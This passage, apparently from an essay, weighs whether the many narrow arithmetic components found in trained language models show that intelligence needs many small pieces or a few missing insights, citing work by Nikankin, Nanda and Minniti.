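As Sutton would have expected, training produced both the rule for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 in Meta's model and the component that Anthropic's model uses for sums and citations. No one at either company designed them, so the 3,200 neurons are not evidence that the model's designers needed 3,200 ideas.

One design idea may also affect many skills. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) presents a language model whose design can express some computations that an ordinary Transformer can't, and uses the quantization model to explain why this would make training more efficient. If predicting text involves a very large number of small tasks, a design that makes more of them learnable could reduce error broadly. A single change to the architecture might then lead to thousands of new components inside the trained network.

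A supporter of the few-insights view can also argue that a model may learn many narrow rules because it lacks the right idea, in which case those rules tell us little about what intelligence requires. A short program can add numbers of any length without a mistake, while a model that needs thousands of neurons still gets some sums wrong. Nikankin and colleagues suggest something close to this when they say that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to how developers design and train models. Nanda's network shows that ordinary training can sometimes find a compact method, so an idea that made this happen more often could replace many narrow rules at once.

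The reply is strong for arithmetic, where we know a short method exists, but weaker for much of what people know. No rule would let someone work out that Austin is the capital of Texas, and even in arithmetic people memorise that 6 + 9 is 15 before they learn to carry. Nikankin's models also treated each number up to some limit as a single symbol, which made it hard to use the digit-by-digit method that children learn. Some of the narrow rules may come from that choice rather than from a deeper limitation in the models.

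A direct test would be to change the training and see whether general methods replace narrow ones. Minniti and colleagues took a small step in this direction with a Transformer that turns numerals into English number names. They added the task's component steps as extra training targets and found that the network generalised better. But they could do this only because they already knew the steps. If people have to supply such steps for each new task, the work will look like Hanson's slow accumulation of small pieces. A general way for a network to discover the steps by itself would be much closer to the kind of insight Yudkowsky thought was missing.
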